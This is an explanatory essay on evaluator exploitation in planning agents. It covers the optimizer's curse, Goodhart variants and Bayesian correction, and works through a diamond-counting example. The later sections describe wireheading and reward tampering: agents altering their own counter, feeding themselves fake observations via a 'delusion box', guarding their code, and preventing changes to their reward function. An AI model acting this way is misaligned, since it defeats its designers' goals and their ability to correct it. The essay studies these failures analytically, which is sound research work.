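# Can an agent exploit its own evaluator by mistake?

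## A planning agent, its evaluator and the puzzle

In the theory of artificial agents, an evaluator is the part of an agent that scores each plan, or the outcome the agent predicts for it. The agent uses these scores to choose its plans. A chess program that rates positions has an evaluator, and, loosely speaking, a person weighing three job offers has one too.

A company that pays its salespeople by the number of contracts they sign will get many small contracts. This is clearly a failure, because the company wanted revenue and the number of contracts was only a proxy for it. The case is harder when the evaluator belongs to the agent itself and is not obviously a proxy for anything. If an agent simply values whatever its evaluator scores highly, then a plan with an absurdly high score succeeds by the agent's own measure, and it is unclear in what sense the plan could be a failure. Researchers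 in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people want from them, debated this in 2022 and 2023, largely in exchanges that followed a series of posts by the researcher Alex Turner. Turner objected to building agents around graders, his word for evaluation procedures whose scores an agent tries to raise.

### The simplest planning agent

The simplest agent that can plan has three parts. A generator proposes a plan, p, which is a sequence of actions. A world model, M, predicts the outcome of carrying the plan out, M(p). An evaluator, U, turns that outcome into a number. The score of a plan is therefore

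V(p) = U(M(p))

and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score among the set P that its generator proposed:

p* = argmax V(p), for p in P

"Argmax" means "the p for which V(p) is largest". Search means generating candidate plans and keeping those that score best.

The puzzle arises from a difference between M and U. M makes predictions, which can be false. If M(p) contains three hundred diamonds, and the agent carries out p and finds two hundred, then M was wrong, whatever anybody wanted. U takes in an outcome and returns a number, and by default no later observation contains a different number to compare it with. Anyone who says that U made an error therefore has to specify what the error was about.

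The set P also matters, because the agent can only choose among plans that its generator proposes. A larger set will usually contain better plans, but if scores can be wrong, it will also contain more plans whose scores are too high. The highest-scoring plan in a wide search therefore tends to look better than it is (the optimizer's curse).

Real agents may not be structured so neatly. A neural network trained by trial and error may have no identifiable evaluator, and people seldom rank all their options. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Alex Turner, 2022) gives a rough program for a looser kind of planner. It holds one plan at a time, draws five modifications of that plan from a generative model, predicts the consequences of each, and accepts the first that scores above the current plan. Then it draws again. Turner also called it "a serious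 gloss" to treat an agent as choosing from a fixed list of actions, since a person can also decide what to think about next. In an agent that can do this, the preferences that determine its choices also partly determine which plans it generates.

These complications change how often an agent meets a strange plan, but they do less to settle what we should say about the cases where it does. Suppose Turner's planner has a plan that scores 300, and one of the five modifications scores 10,000 for some silly reason. Unless something else in the agent intervenes, the planner takes that modification, just as the exhaustive ranker would. So the three-part model is good enough for stating the problem, though it may not be enough to solve it.

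### Diamonds, and stones that pass for diamonds

Suppose a designer builds an agent to make diamonds. Its evaluator counts a stone as a diamond if it is hard, clear and brilliant enough, and scores each outcome by the number of stones in it that pass this test. The agent's generator produces four plans.

| Plan | What the agent would do | Real diamonds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mine 100 diamonds | 100 | 100 |
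| B | Synthesise 300 diamonds | 300 | 300 |
| C | Make 10,000 look-alike stones that pass the evaluator's test | 0 | 10,000 |
| D | Alter its own counter to read one million | 0 | Depends on how the agent is built |

Plan C beats A and B by a wide margin because the look-alikes take few resources to make, so the agent can make far more of them.

In plan C, the world model gets everything right. It predicts 10,000 stones and even predicts their chemistry correctly. If the agent had believed that its furnace would make real diamonds when it would actually make glass, there would be no puzzle, because the agent would have a false belief about the furnace and could discover the error by opening the door. In plan C, nothing that happens afterwards surprises the agent. It gets the stones it predicted, and when it applies its test to them again, the result is still 10,000.

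Plan D's score depends on how the agent is built. If the evaluator takes in the predicted number of stones in the world, D scores zero, because altering a counter adds no stones. If it takes in the predicted reading of the counter, D scores a million and beats everything else on the list. D is tampering, which means changing the evaluator or its inputs. With C, the agent leaves the evaluator unchanged and finds something that the evaluator rates too highly, if "too highly" makes sense here.

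In C, the agent is usually said to *exploit* its evaluator, meaning that it chooses a plan because of a feature that raises the plan's score without serving the score's purpose. The agent need not know that its test has a gap, or look for one. It goes through the list, and C scores highest because the look-alikes pass. Whether the agent has done anything wrong depends on what the score is for, and that purpose must belong to someone.

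### The puzzle as an argument

A sceptic about self-exploitation can reason as follows.

1. An agent's values are whatever its evaluator scores highly.
2. An act is a malfunction only if it falls short of a standard that binds the agent.
3. The top-scoring plan meets that standard.
4. Plan C is the top-scoring plan. So an agent that chooses C does not malfunction.

Premise 3 mostly follows from premise 1. If an agent's values are whatever scores highly, and the only standard that binds it is its own values, then the top-scoring plan meets that standard. Anyone who accepts premise 1 and this view of what binds an agent has already accepted most of the conclusion.

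Some people in the debate reasoned this way, or at least found the reasoning tempting. Turner reprints part of a document thread in which an unnamed correspondent considers a possible reply to worries about exploitation, that an agent searching for high scores on its own shard cannot be searching for errors because there is "no such thing as an error in the shard". (Turner uses "shard" to mean a learned influence on an agent's decisions, such as a pull towards diamonds.) The correspondent answered that this is true only from the agent's perspective, and that from the human's perspective the agent is looking for places where the shard's rating exceeds what the human wants. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put it more strongly, calling it a "type error" to talk of mistakes in the evaluator of an agent that does not reason about its evaluator at all.

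The argument is valid, so whoever thinks that C is a malfunction has to reject a premise.

The most natural premise to reject is premise 1. On this view, the agent values diamonds, and the number 10,000 is only its guess at how many the plan would yield. C then scores highly without serving the agent's values at all, which gives the word "exploit" a clear sense. An evaluator of this sort is an *estimating evaluator*, because its scores estimate something else and so can be wrong about it. The scores of a *terminal evaluator* settle what the agent values, so there is nothing further for them to be wrong about. Premise 1 is true only of agents with terminal evaluators. But both kinds of evaluator can contain exactly the same U, with the same gap in the same test, so we can't distinguish them by the formula V(p) = U(M(p)).

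One can also reject premise 1 by saying that the agent has values that its evaluator lacks. Perhaps it would regret the look-alikes if it thought harder, or perhaps some other part of it would object. This is a bolder claim than saying that scores are estimates, since it requires a further standard inside the agent for judging the evaluator, and the defender has to say what that standard is.

Another objection to premise 2 starts from the fact that a lock that opens to any key malfunctions, although no standard binds a lock in the way that a promise binds a person. It malfunctions because people gave locks a job. An artificial agent is also an artefact, so perhaps C is a malfunction just because the designer wanted diamonds. The sceptic can accept this with little damage to their argument, because a lock can malfunction without making a mistake, and the question is whether the agent makes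 one.

Anyone who rejects premise 3 but leaves the evaluator in charge has to base the objection on the search. An agent that can apply its evaluator to its own planning methods may give a low score to the plan "search everything and take the winner". If it does, the winner of a blind search is not what the agent's values favour. This is the idea behind reflective correction.

Finally, one can accept the whole argument and say that an agent with a terminal evaluator makes no mistake in choosing C, and that its designer made the mistake. This concedes less than it seems to, because the designer still has 10,000 worthless stones and no diamonds.

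The premises all hold whatever U takes as its input. That input decided plan D's score, so it affects only which plan scores highest. If an agent's evaluator reads the counter, D replaces C in step 4, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

### Three things an error could be measured against

Most of the disagreement about C comes from people judging it by different standards of correctness without saying so. A standard of correctness is whatever someone compares a score with when they call the score an error. In the diamond case, the standard could be what the designer intended, some fact in the world, or the agent's own deeper values.

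C is an error by the designer's standard. The designer wanted diamonds but wrote a test that lets other stones through. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, illustrates the pattern with a version of the King Midas story. The king asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold, and the genie grants the wish, so his food and his daughter turn to gold too. Van Roy explains that the king specified his preferences inaccurately and the genie optimised the specification. The result is a disaster for the king, but it would be odd to say that the genie blundered. An agent with a terminal evaluator is in much the same position when it picks C. It has no reason of its own to care about the designer's standard unless it already wants what the designer wants.

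A jeweller could settle whether the stones in C are diamonds without asking about anyone's values, but the answer shows an error in the evaluator's score only if the score was a claim about diamonds. The stones are not rubies either, and nobody counts that against the evaluator. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a room at 20 is wrong because people make and use thermometers to report temperature. The designer might have made the score a claim about diamonds, or the agent might make it one by how it uses the score, for example if it would revise the score after a chemist's report. If the link to diamonds comes only from the designer, judging the score by the facts is another way of judging it by the designer's intention.

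If the agent has deeper values of its own, they would make C an error that it has reason to regret and avoid. Vivek Hebbar proposed a framework of this kind in a comment that Turner quotes. In it, the agent is committed to an idealised utility function that its internal evaluator only roughly approximates, so a plan can score highly on the evaluator and low on the ideal. Turner liked the comment but doubted that people have any such function behind their ordinary motives. In his view, nothing lies beneath the everyday influences on a person's decisions, and there is "no secret other source of caring".

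The three standards can disagree, which is the best reason to distinguish them. Suppose a designer makes stage jewellery, says "diamonds" out of habit, and would be delighted with look-alikes. By that designer's intention, C is the best of the four plans. If the agent cares about real diamonds but has a faulty test for them, C is still an error by the agent's own values. If instead the designer wants real diamonds and the agent cares only about sparkle, C is an error by the designer's intention but not by the agent's values. Even plan B can be judged either way. Synthesised diamonds are diamonds by any chemical test, but a designer who had promised a customer mined stones would consider B the first error on the list.

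The standard that applies also determines who is in a position to correct the error. If C is wrong only because it doesn't match what the designer intended, the designer has to catch the error, and an agent that understood the complaint might still keep making look-alikes. If C is wrong by the standard of something the agent cares about, whether real diamonds or some deeper value, the agent has a motive to find and fix the flaw in its own test, though it may not be able to.

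## Evaluators that estimate something else, and how search selects their errors

Suppose the diamond agent has an estimating evaluator, so that its score is a forecast of how many diamonds a plan will yield. What would make a score a forecast of anything is a harder question, but for now take it as given. Let V be a plan's score, as before. The letter U already stands for the evaluator, so let W be the quantity that the score estimates, the plan's worth. Then

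V = W + error

An evaluator that always gives the same plan the same score can still have errors that look random. It overrates some plans and underrates others, and the agent doesn't know in advance which errors will affect it because it doesn't know which plans its generator will propose. The calculations below treat each proposed plan as a draw from a large population in which worth and error both vary.

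### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an evaluator's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero among plans of any given value. An agent that always takes the top-scoring plan will still get less, on average, than it forecast. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

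The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in two inequalities. Let a be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is really worth most. Then

V(a) − W(a) ≥ V(a) − W(b) ≥ V(b) − W(b)

The first inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second because a scores at least as high as b. The left-hand side is the agent's disappointment, the amount by which the chosen plan falls short of its score. The right-hand side is the error in b's score. That error averages zero because the choice of b depends only on what the plans are worth, not on their scores. The disappointment therefore averages at least zero and, ties aside, more than zero whenever the agent has some chance of picking a plan other than b.

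Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly 0, scored with normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, all of it error. With ten such options, it averages 1.54. The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from the 2007 correction to the paper, because an error in the original simulation had given a disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54, and 0.00 instead of 0.07.

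Errors that all the options share don't have this effect. An analyst who overestimates the oil in a field will overrate every plan for developing it, and choosing the best-looking plan doesn't select for that mistake. The company may still be disappointed, but no more often than it is pleasantly surprised.

### What a wider search buys

When every option is worth the same, the agent gains nothing by searching. Suppose instead that worth, W, also varies, and that W and the error are independent and standard normal. The agent sees only their sum, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

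The highest of n independent draws lies below some value v only if all n of them do. The probability of this is F(v)^n, where F(v) is the chance that a single draw lies below v. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, so its average is

∫ v · n · F(v)^(n−1) · f(v) dv

where f is the density of a single draw. For ten standard normal draws, the integral comes to 1.54. The scores here are √2 times as spread out, so the best of ten scores averages 2.18. Worth and error have the same spread and contribute equally to a high score, so on average half of any score is worth. The winner of ten is therefore worth about 1.09. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

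| Plans searched | Average score of the winner | Average worth of the winner | Worth with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The disappointment, which is the gap between the second and third columns, grows with every row, but so does the value of the winning plan. An agent that searches 1,000 plans does more than twice as well as one that searches ten, and at every search width it gets about 71% of the value it would have got with a perfect evaluator. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Goodhart's Curse* is otherwise pessimistic about searching hard with flawed scores, but it acknowledges that searching hard helps in a similar case. If two normally distributed quantities are positively correlated and only one is observable, picking the highest observed value is still the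 best way to get a high value of the other.

So the optimizer's curse alone is not a reason to avoid searching widely. An agent that draws one plan at random does not overestimate its plan on average, but that plan is worth 0 on average.

### When wider search stops helping

The reassuring result in the table depends on the normal distribution's very thin tails. A plan could score 10 by having a worth of 5 and an error of 5, or a worth of 0 and an error of 10. With normal distributions, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because two fairly rare draws are far more likely than one extremely rare draw. A high score is therefore good evidence of high worth.

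The error could instead have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, the error might exceed t with probability 1/t³. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 plans, while a worth above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs about once in 400 million. Nearly every plan that scores 10 will therefore have an ordinary worth and an extreme error, and higher scores are even stronger evidence of an extreme error.

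Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They took a score that is the sum of a plan's worth and an independent error, and studied the average worth of plans that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the tail of worth is sufficiently lighter, their average worth approaches that of all plans as the threshold rises. If the error has a very light tail, as with a normal distribution, and worth has no upper limit, their average worth grows without bound.

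A simple case shows how the reversal happens. Suppose worths and errors are still standard normal, but one plan in 1,000 also has a flaw that inflates its score by hundreds or more, and the inflation varies so widely that it alone decides which flawed plan scores highest. The agent does as well as in the table if its search contains no flawed plan, but otherwise it picks a flawed plan, whose worth averages 0. On average, the best of 10 plans is then worth 1.08, only slightly less than in the table, and the best of 100 is worth 1.60. The best of 1,000 is worth only 0.84, because the search now includes a flawed plan 63% of the time, and the best of 10,000 is worth almost nothing. An agent that had tried only searches of 10 and 100 plans would have seen its results improve and had no reason to stop at 100.

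El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They found that normally distributed errors do little harm. But when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and worth are negatively correlated among the top scores. The best high-scoring plans are then more likely to score a little below the top.

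Light tails are not sufficient if the size of the error depends on the worth. Kwa and colleagues give an example where worth is standard normal, plans with a worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans have no error. The scores are unbiased at every level of worth, and no tail is heavy. Yet at high scores, mediocre plans with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues say the winner's expected worth approaches 0 as the search widens. The limit seems to be 1 instead, because the mediocre plans with a worth nearest 1 need the least luck to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues' point holds either way, because the winner's worth levels off, whereas with a perfect evaluator it would keep growing.

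There is little evidence on whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the kind of model that developers use to score a language model's answers during training. They could not observe the errors directly, so they looked at the scores given to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some generated by a language model. Most of these scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But Kwa and colleagues could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and they thought the errors were probably not independent of quality. They suspected that this dependence explained why quality fell in earlier experiments as a system pushed its score higher.

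### Two forms of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The causal form involves someone intervening in the system, and the adversarial form involves other agents with their own goals. The regressional and extremal forms require only selection, so they can arise when a single agent chooses plans with its own evaluator.

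In the regressional form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form "cannot be avoided". In their simplest model, which is the one behind the table above, the measure is the goal plus normal noise, and the only harm is that the winner is worth less than its score.

In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal well in ordinary cases, but selection moves the agent to cases where it doesn't. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The measure may be a simplification fitted to ordinary cases, so that the terms it leaves out become important at the extremes. Or the relationship between the measure and the goal may change past some point, as when the wind is stronger than a gauge was built for and the gauge reads too low.

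Plan C, the 10,000 look-alike stones, is a case of extremal Goodhart. Almost every mined stone that passes the agent's test may well be a diamond, which would make the test an excellent measure for mined stones. But the agent's generator also proposes stones that a factory could make, and the test is close to worthless for those. The 10,000 stones come from this second group, so they are not an unlucky draw from the test's errors on mined stones.

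Heavy-tailed error is formally noise added to the goal, as in the regressional form, but the result resembles the extremal form because at high scores the measure no longer provides any information about worth. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because the measure's behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

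### Correcting the scores before choosing

The Bayesian remedy is Smith and Winkler's own proposal. Instead of treating a score as the plan's worth, the agent treats it as evidence about the plan's worth and combines it with a prior, meaning what it believed about plans of that kind before it saw the score. It then ranks the plans by the result,

m(p) = E[W(p) | everything the agent knows]

which is the agent's best estimate of the plan's worth. If worth and error are both normal, then

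m = μ + k(V − μ), where k = (variance of worth) / (variance of worth + variance of error)

and μ is the average worth of plans of that kind. *Posterior mean* (2026) explains the same formula as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observation, in which each counts in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance). In the table above both variances are 1, so k is one half. The agent that found a plan scoring 4.58 among 1,000 would expect 2.29 from it, and on average it would get 2.29.

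An agent that chooses the plan with the highest m has no expected disappointment, whatever the distributions are. By definition, m is a plan's expected worth given everything the agent knows. The choice depends only on what the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing new about a plan from seeing it win, and the winner's expected worth is still its m. No other plan has a higher expected worth given what the agent knows.

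The raw scores were unbiased too, but that was given the true worths, which the agent doesn't know. It knows the scores, and given a high score, the error is more likely to be positive than negative. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning". The statistical idea is ordinary, and the statistician Andrew Gelman recalled in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he and his colleagues had published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

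If the plans all have the same prior and the same normal errors, the correction multiplies every score's distance from the average by the same k. The order of the plans stays the same, so the agent picks the same plan and only its forecast changes. The new forecast can still matter if the agent also has a safe alternative that it knows to be worth 1.5. It would choose the winner of its ten-plan search over the alternative if it used the raw score of 2.18, but not if it used the corrected estimate of 1.09.

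When some scores are noisier than others, the order can change too. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with its number of coins plus noise from a pair of dice. The reader knows how noisy each label is. One label shows 50 and has very little noise. The other nine are very noisy, each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they show 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone going by the labels alone would take the box marked 60.

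The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. So nearly all the variation among the labels is probably noise, and k is about 0.07. The corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is about 49 coins, slightly less than the 50 in the reliable box. The commenter had actually put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

With heavy-tailed errors, the correction can reverse the order of plans even when every plan has the same error distribution. In the case where one plan in 1,000 has a large flaw, an agent that knows this will treat a score of 400 as a sure sign of a flaw, estimate the plan's worth at 0 and choose a plan that scores 4.5 instead. It then gets very nearly the 2.29 that a search of 1,000 plans yields without any flaws. Wide search is therefore useful again if the agent knows the distribution of its evaluator's errors.

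People can know about the problem and still not correct for it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, which also published Smith and Winkler's paper. All but two of the 55 evaluated their recommended policies with a method known to overstate the benefits for this kind of reason.

### A flawed prior

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that correcting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. This is a mistake if the prior is right, because the new estimates are already conditional on the scores, so choosing among them introduces no bias. The complaint is much stronger if the prior is wrong. The guarantee of no expected disappointment is relative to the agent's own probabilities, so it holds even for a foolish prior.

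Yudkowsky objects that if the prior or the agent's beliefs about its error variances are badly wrong somewhere, a search through a very large number of options will tend to find those errors. In his example, an agent has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates are off by about $100. An agent that takes the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because the noisier estimates are more likely to be the highest. The correction would protect an agent that knew which estimates were noisy, but if the agent believed that all ten were equally precise, the correction would shrink them all alike and it would choose the same bad action.

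One reply is that a sensible agent would never be certain of its own error model. Suppose an agent believes that its errors are standard normal and finds a plan that scores 400. By the formula, it should expect the plan to be worth 200, which is absurd. Such a score is all but impossible under its model. If the agent had allowed even a one-in-a-billion chance that some plans have enormous flaws, it would conclude from the score that it had found one. Very large flaws are therefore fairly easy to catch.

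The Bayesian remedy works less well against flaws that produce believable scores where the agent trusts its evaluator. Yudkowsky makes a version of this point about agents that are uncertain about their own goals. If an agent ever underestimates how far its score might be from the truth, it will sometimes be confident and wrong, and optimization will select for those cases. This matters more as the search widens. If one plan in a million has such a flaw, an agent that considers ten plans will almost never find one, while an agent that considers a billion will find about a thousand. The remedy therefore protects an agent well if it searches modestly and knows roughly how its evaluator errs, but small misjudgements in the prior can defeat it when the search is very large.

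### When acting on a score is a mistake

These results give a definition of self-exploitation for agents whose scores are estimates. Such an agent exploits its evaluator by mistake when it acts on a score that differs from its own best estimate of the plan's worth, given everything it knows, including that it found the plan by searching.

The last clause is there because two plans can have the same score and different histories. If a mined stone passes a test for diamond, it is very probably a diamond, but if somebody kept altering a stone until it passed, it is very probably something else. An agent that applies a prior formed on mined stones to altered ones is ignoring its knowledge that they were altered. Similarly, if the score's error is easier to raise than the plan's worth, a planner that keeps modifying a plan and accepts whatever raises the score should trust the final score less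 than the same score on a plan drawn at random.

Plan C is a mistake under the definition, and showing this requires no statistics. The agent's world model already predicts the chemistry of the stones, so if the agent knows what diamonds are made of, its own best estimate of the number of diamonds is 0. If it acts on its evaluator's estimate of 10,000 instead, it makes a mistake that it could discover before making any stones.

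An agent whose best estimate was 300 diamonds, and that got 200 because a furnace cracked, was unlucky and has not exploited its evaluator. Neither has an agent that chooses the top-scoring plan and expects the right amount from it. An agent that chooses the right plan but expects too much from it is a mild case, because the overestimate does no harm unless it affects another decision, such as how much money to borrow for the furnace.

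A harder case is an agent whose best estimate is badly wrong. Suppose its world model contains no chemistry, and nothing it has seen suggests that a stone could pass the test without being a diamond. Then its best estimate for plan C may be close to 10,000, and choosing C reflects a false belief about stones, which a chemist could correct, rather than self-exploitation by this definition. That seems only partly right to me, because "everything the agent knows" is vaguer than the formula makes it look.

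An agent may have all the facts it needs without having put them together. Suppose it knows that the look-alikes burn differently from diamonds and that stones of the same kind burn alike, but has never drawn the conclusion. Its best estimate is 10,000 if "best estimate" means the one it has already reached, and 0 if it means the one it would reach after a minute's thought. The second reading is more useful, at least where the thinking is quick and the stakes are high, because an agent that acts on a wild score without a minute's thought has made a mistake it could have avoided. It is hard to blame an agent for skipping thinking that would take a century, and the definition gives no clear cutoff between these cases.

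## What the evaluator scores: sensory signals, predicted outcomes or its own output

When people say that an agent "maximizes its evaluator", they may mean that it uses its score to forecast diamonds, that it wants its counter to show a high number, or that it wants to find plans its evaluator will rate highly. All three kinds of agent can contain the same test for diamonds and the same world model, but they choose differently among plans A to D because they maximize different quantities.

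| Design | Quantity the agent tries to make large | Plan C (look-alikes) | Plan D (altered counter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | r₁ + … + r_m | Beats A and B | Beats everything |
| Observation | U(a₁, o₁, …, a_m, o_m) | Beats A and B | Wins if U trusts the altered readings |
| Outcome | U(s) | Beats everything | Scores 0 |
| Evaluation | G(p) | Beats A and B, but the agent looks for plans that fool the evaluator more | Depends on which output the agent wants |

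Here r₁ to r_m are the counter's readings at each future step, the a's and o's are the agent's actions and observations, s is the resulting state of the world, and U is the evaluator as it is now. G(p) is the evaluator's verdict on the plan itself. An agent can't be sure of future readings, observations or states, so it averages over the futures that its world model considers possible:

V(p) = E[quantity | p]

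It needs no average for G(p), because it can find that number by running its evaluator on the plan.

### An agent that wants high readings

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. If the reward reaches the agent through a sensor, interfering with the sensor is one way to raise it. Researchers often call this wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

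In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the problem using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs directly. When the environment sends the observation x, the agent receives d(x), where d is a program the agent can rewrite. At the start, d returns x unchanged. Plan D amounts to replacing d with a program that returns one million whatever x is.

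The four agents compared are modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which no computer could run. They differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 at every step |
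| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, the sooner the better | Feeds itself the shortest sequence of such observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many hypotheses about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent is a short calculation. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box, and let r be the average reward that it expects if it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P × 1 per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box. The first amount exceeds the second once

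P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects an average of 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

The goal-seeking agent will try the box at a much lower probability of success, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If two fake observations would satisfy its goal and the real work would take ten steps, the box is worth trying once the probability that it works exceeds 1 in 256.

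The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends only on its observations, yet it mostly avoids using the box. It gains by learning which hypotheses are false, and it learns nothing about the world from observations that it wrote itself. So whether an agent that is scored on sensory data deludes itself depends on whether the box can supply what its evaluator rewards. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims mostly without full proofs, and their result for the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows its environment. They expect the learning version to behave the same way. A knowledge-seeking agent would be a poor choice to run a diamond factory, though, because it values diamonds only for what it can learn from them.

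Among the agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose own code the environment can overwrite. They argue that, in a special case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It can get the maximum reward at every step as long as its code is intact, so the only remaining threat is having that code overwritten. A diamond agent of this kind would alter its counter and then guard itself and the counter, so it may still have a use for accurate observations.

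In another of Ring and Orseau's examples, which involves no box, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon discovers that it can drive in circles. The robot's sensors report its movements accurately, so this is closer to plan C than to plan D. The signal design gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan to the other. If somebody welded the counter shut, the agent would choose C instead of D. Ring and Orseau comment that such an agent, from its own perspective, "is just doing its job".

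### Scoring the future with the present evaluator

Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reward-maximizing agents will pursue rewards whether or not doing so achieves what their designers wanted. Dewey's alternative is the observation design, in which the agent has a utility function over whole histories of its actions and observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

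Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value* compares two ways of connecting an agent to a box that calculates utility. An agent that learns to predict the box's output, and plans to make that output large, will eventually modify or remove the box if doing so brings more reward. A designer can instead have the agent use the box to score possible futures while it is planning. When this agent considers modifying the box, the unmodified box scores the result and gives no extra credit for the modification.

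Suppose the diamond agent considers rewriting its test so that gravel counts as diamond. It could then gather a million pieces of gravel, which its new evaluator would score at a million. But the agent uses its present evaluator to decide whether to do the rewrite, and that evaluator scores a million pieces of gravel at zero. The agent therefore rejects the plan and synthesises 300 diamonds instead, or makes the 10,000 look-alikes if that plan is on its list.

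An online critic objected that any real implementation of Dewey's agent would also have to be a reward maximizer. Dewey replied that a reward maximizer tries to bring about futures in which it receives high rewards, so it may manipulate whoever gives them, whereas his agent tries to bring about futures that score highly according to U. A number inside the machine rises in both cases, but only the reward maximizer has the goal of receiving that number.

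The observation formula does not guarantee this result, however. Dewey's paper proves that any agent can be written in that form. If U adds up the counter's readings, the formula describes the signal maximizer again, and plan D scores highest. The goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's comparison also judges the future by a fixed function, but it still feeds itself fake observations because that function depends only on its observations.

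Tom Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering in reinforcement learning distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the information it receives. Their remedy for the first is current-reward-function optimization. The agent predicts future states, including states in which somebody has altered its reward function, and scores them all with the function it has now, so it gains nothing by altering the function. If it expects its later choices to follow the altered function, it also has a reason to prevent the alteration. But the agent can still gain by changing the information. For example, if the reward function looks for diamonds in camera images, the agent can put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera.

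### Scoring the world instead of the senses

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a remedy for false inputs in which the agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are in the kitchen, and because he hears nothing he concludes that they are resting. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model of the house rather than from what he currently sees. Watching a film doesn't change that model, because he knows films are make-believe.

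In his formula, q is the model that best explains the history h, and z is one possible sequence of the model's hidden states. The utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all z

Suppose the agent cares only about whether a safe contains a diamond, with a utility of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The sum then reduces to the probability that the safe contains a diamond, given everything the agent has done and seen. Say the agent thinks this probability is 20% and then tapes a photograph of a diamond over the camera. Because its history includes the taping, a sensible model predicts that the camera will now show a diamond whatever the safe contains, so the probability stays at 20%. Putting a mined diamond in the safe might raise it to 95%. An evaluator that read only the camera images could not tell these two histories apart, which is why Hibbard defines utility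 in terms of the agent's actions as well as its observations.

This is the outcome design, under which plan D scores zero.

This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in ways "much simpler than wireheading". Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, an agent that doesn't realise its counter is broken will believe the counter, but its error is a false belief, not a preference for false readings. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

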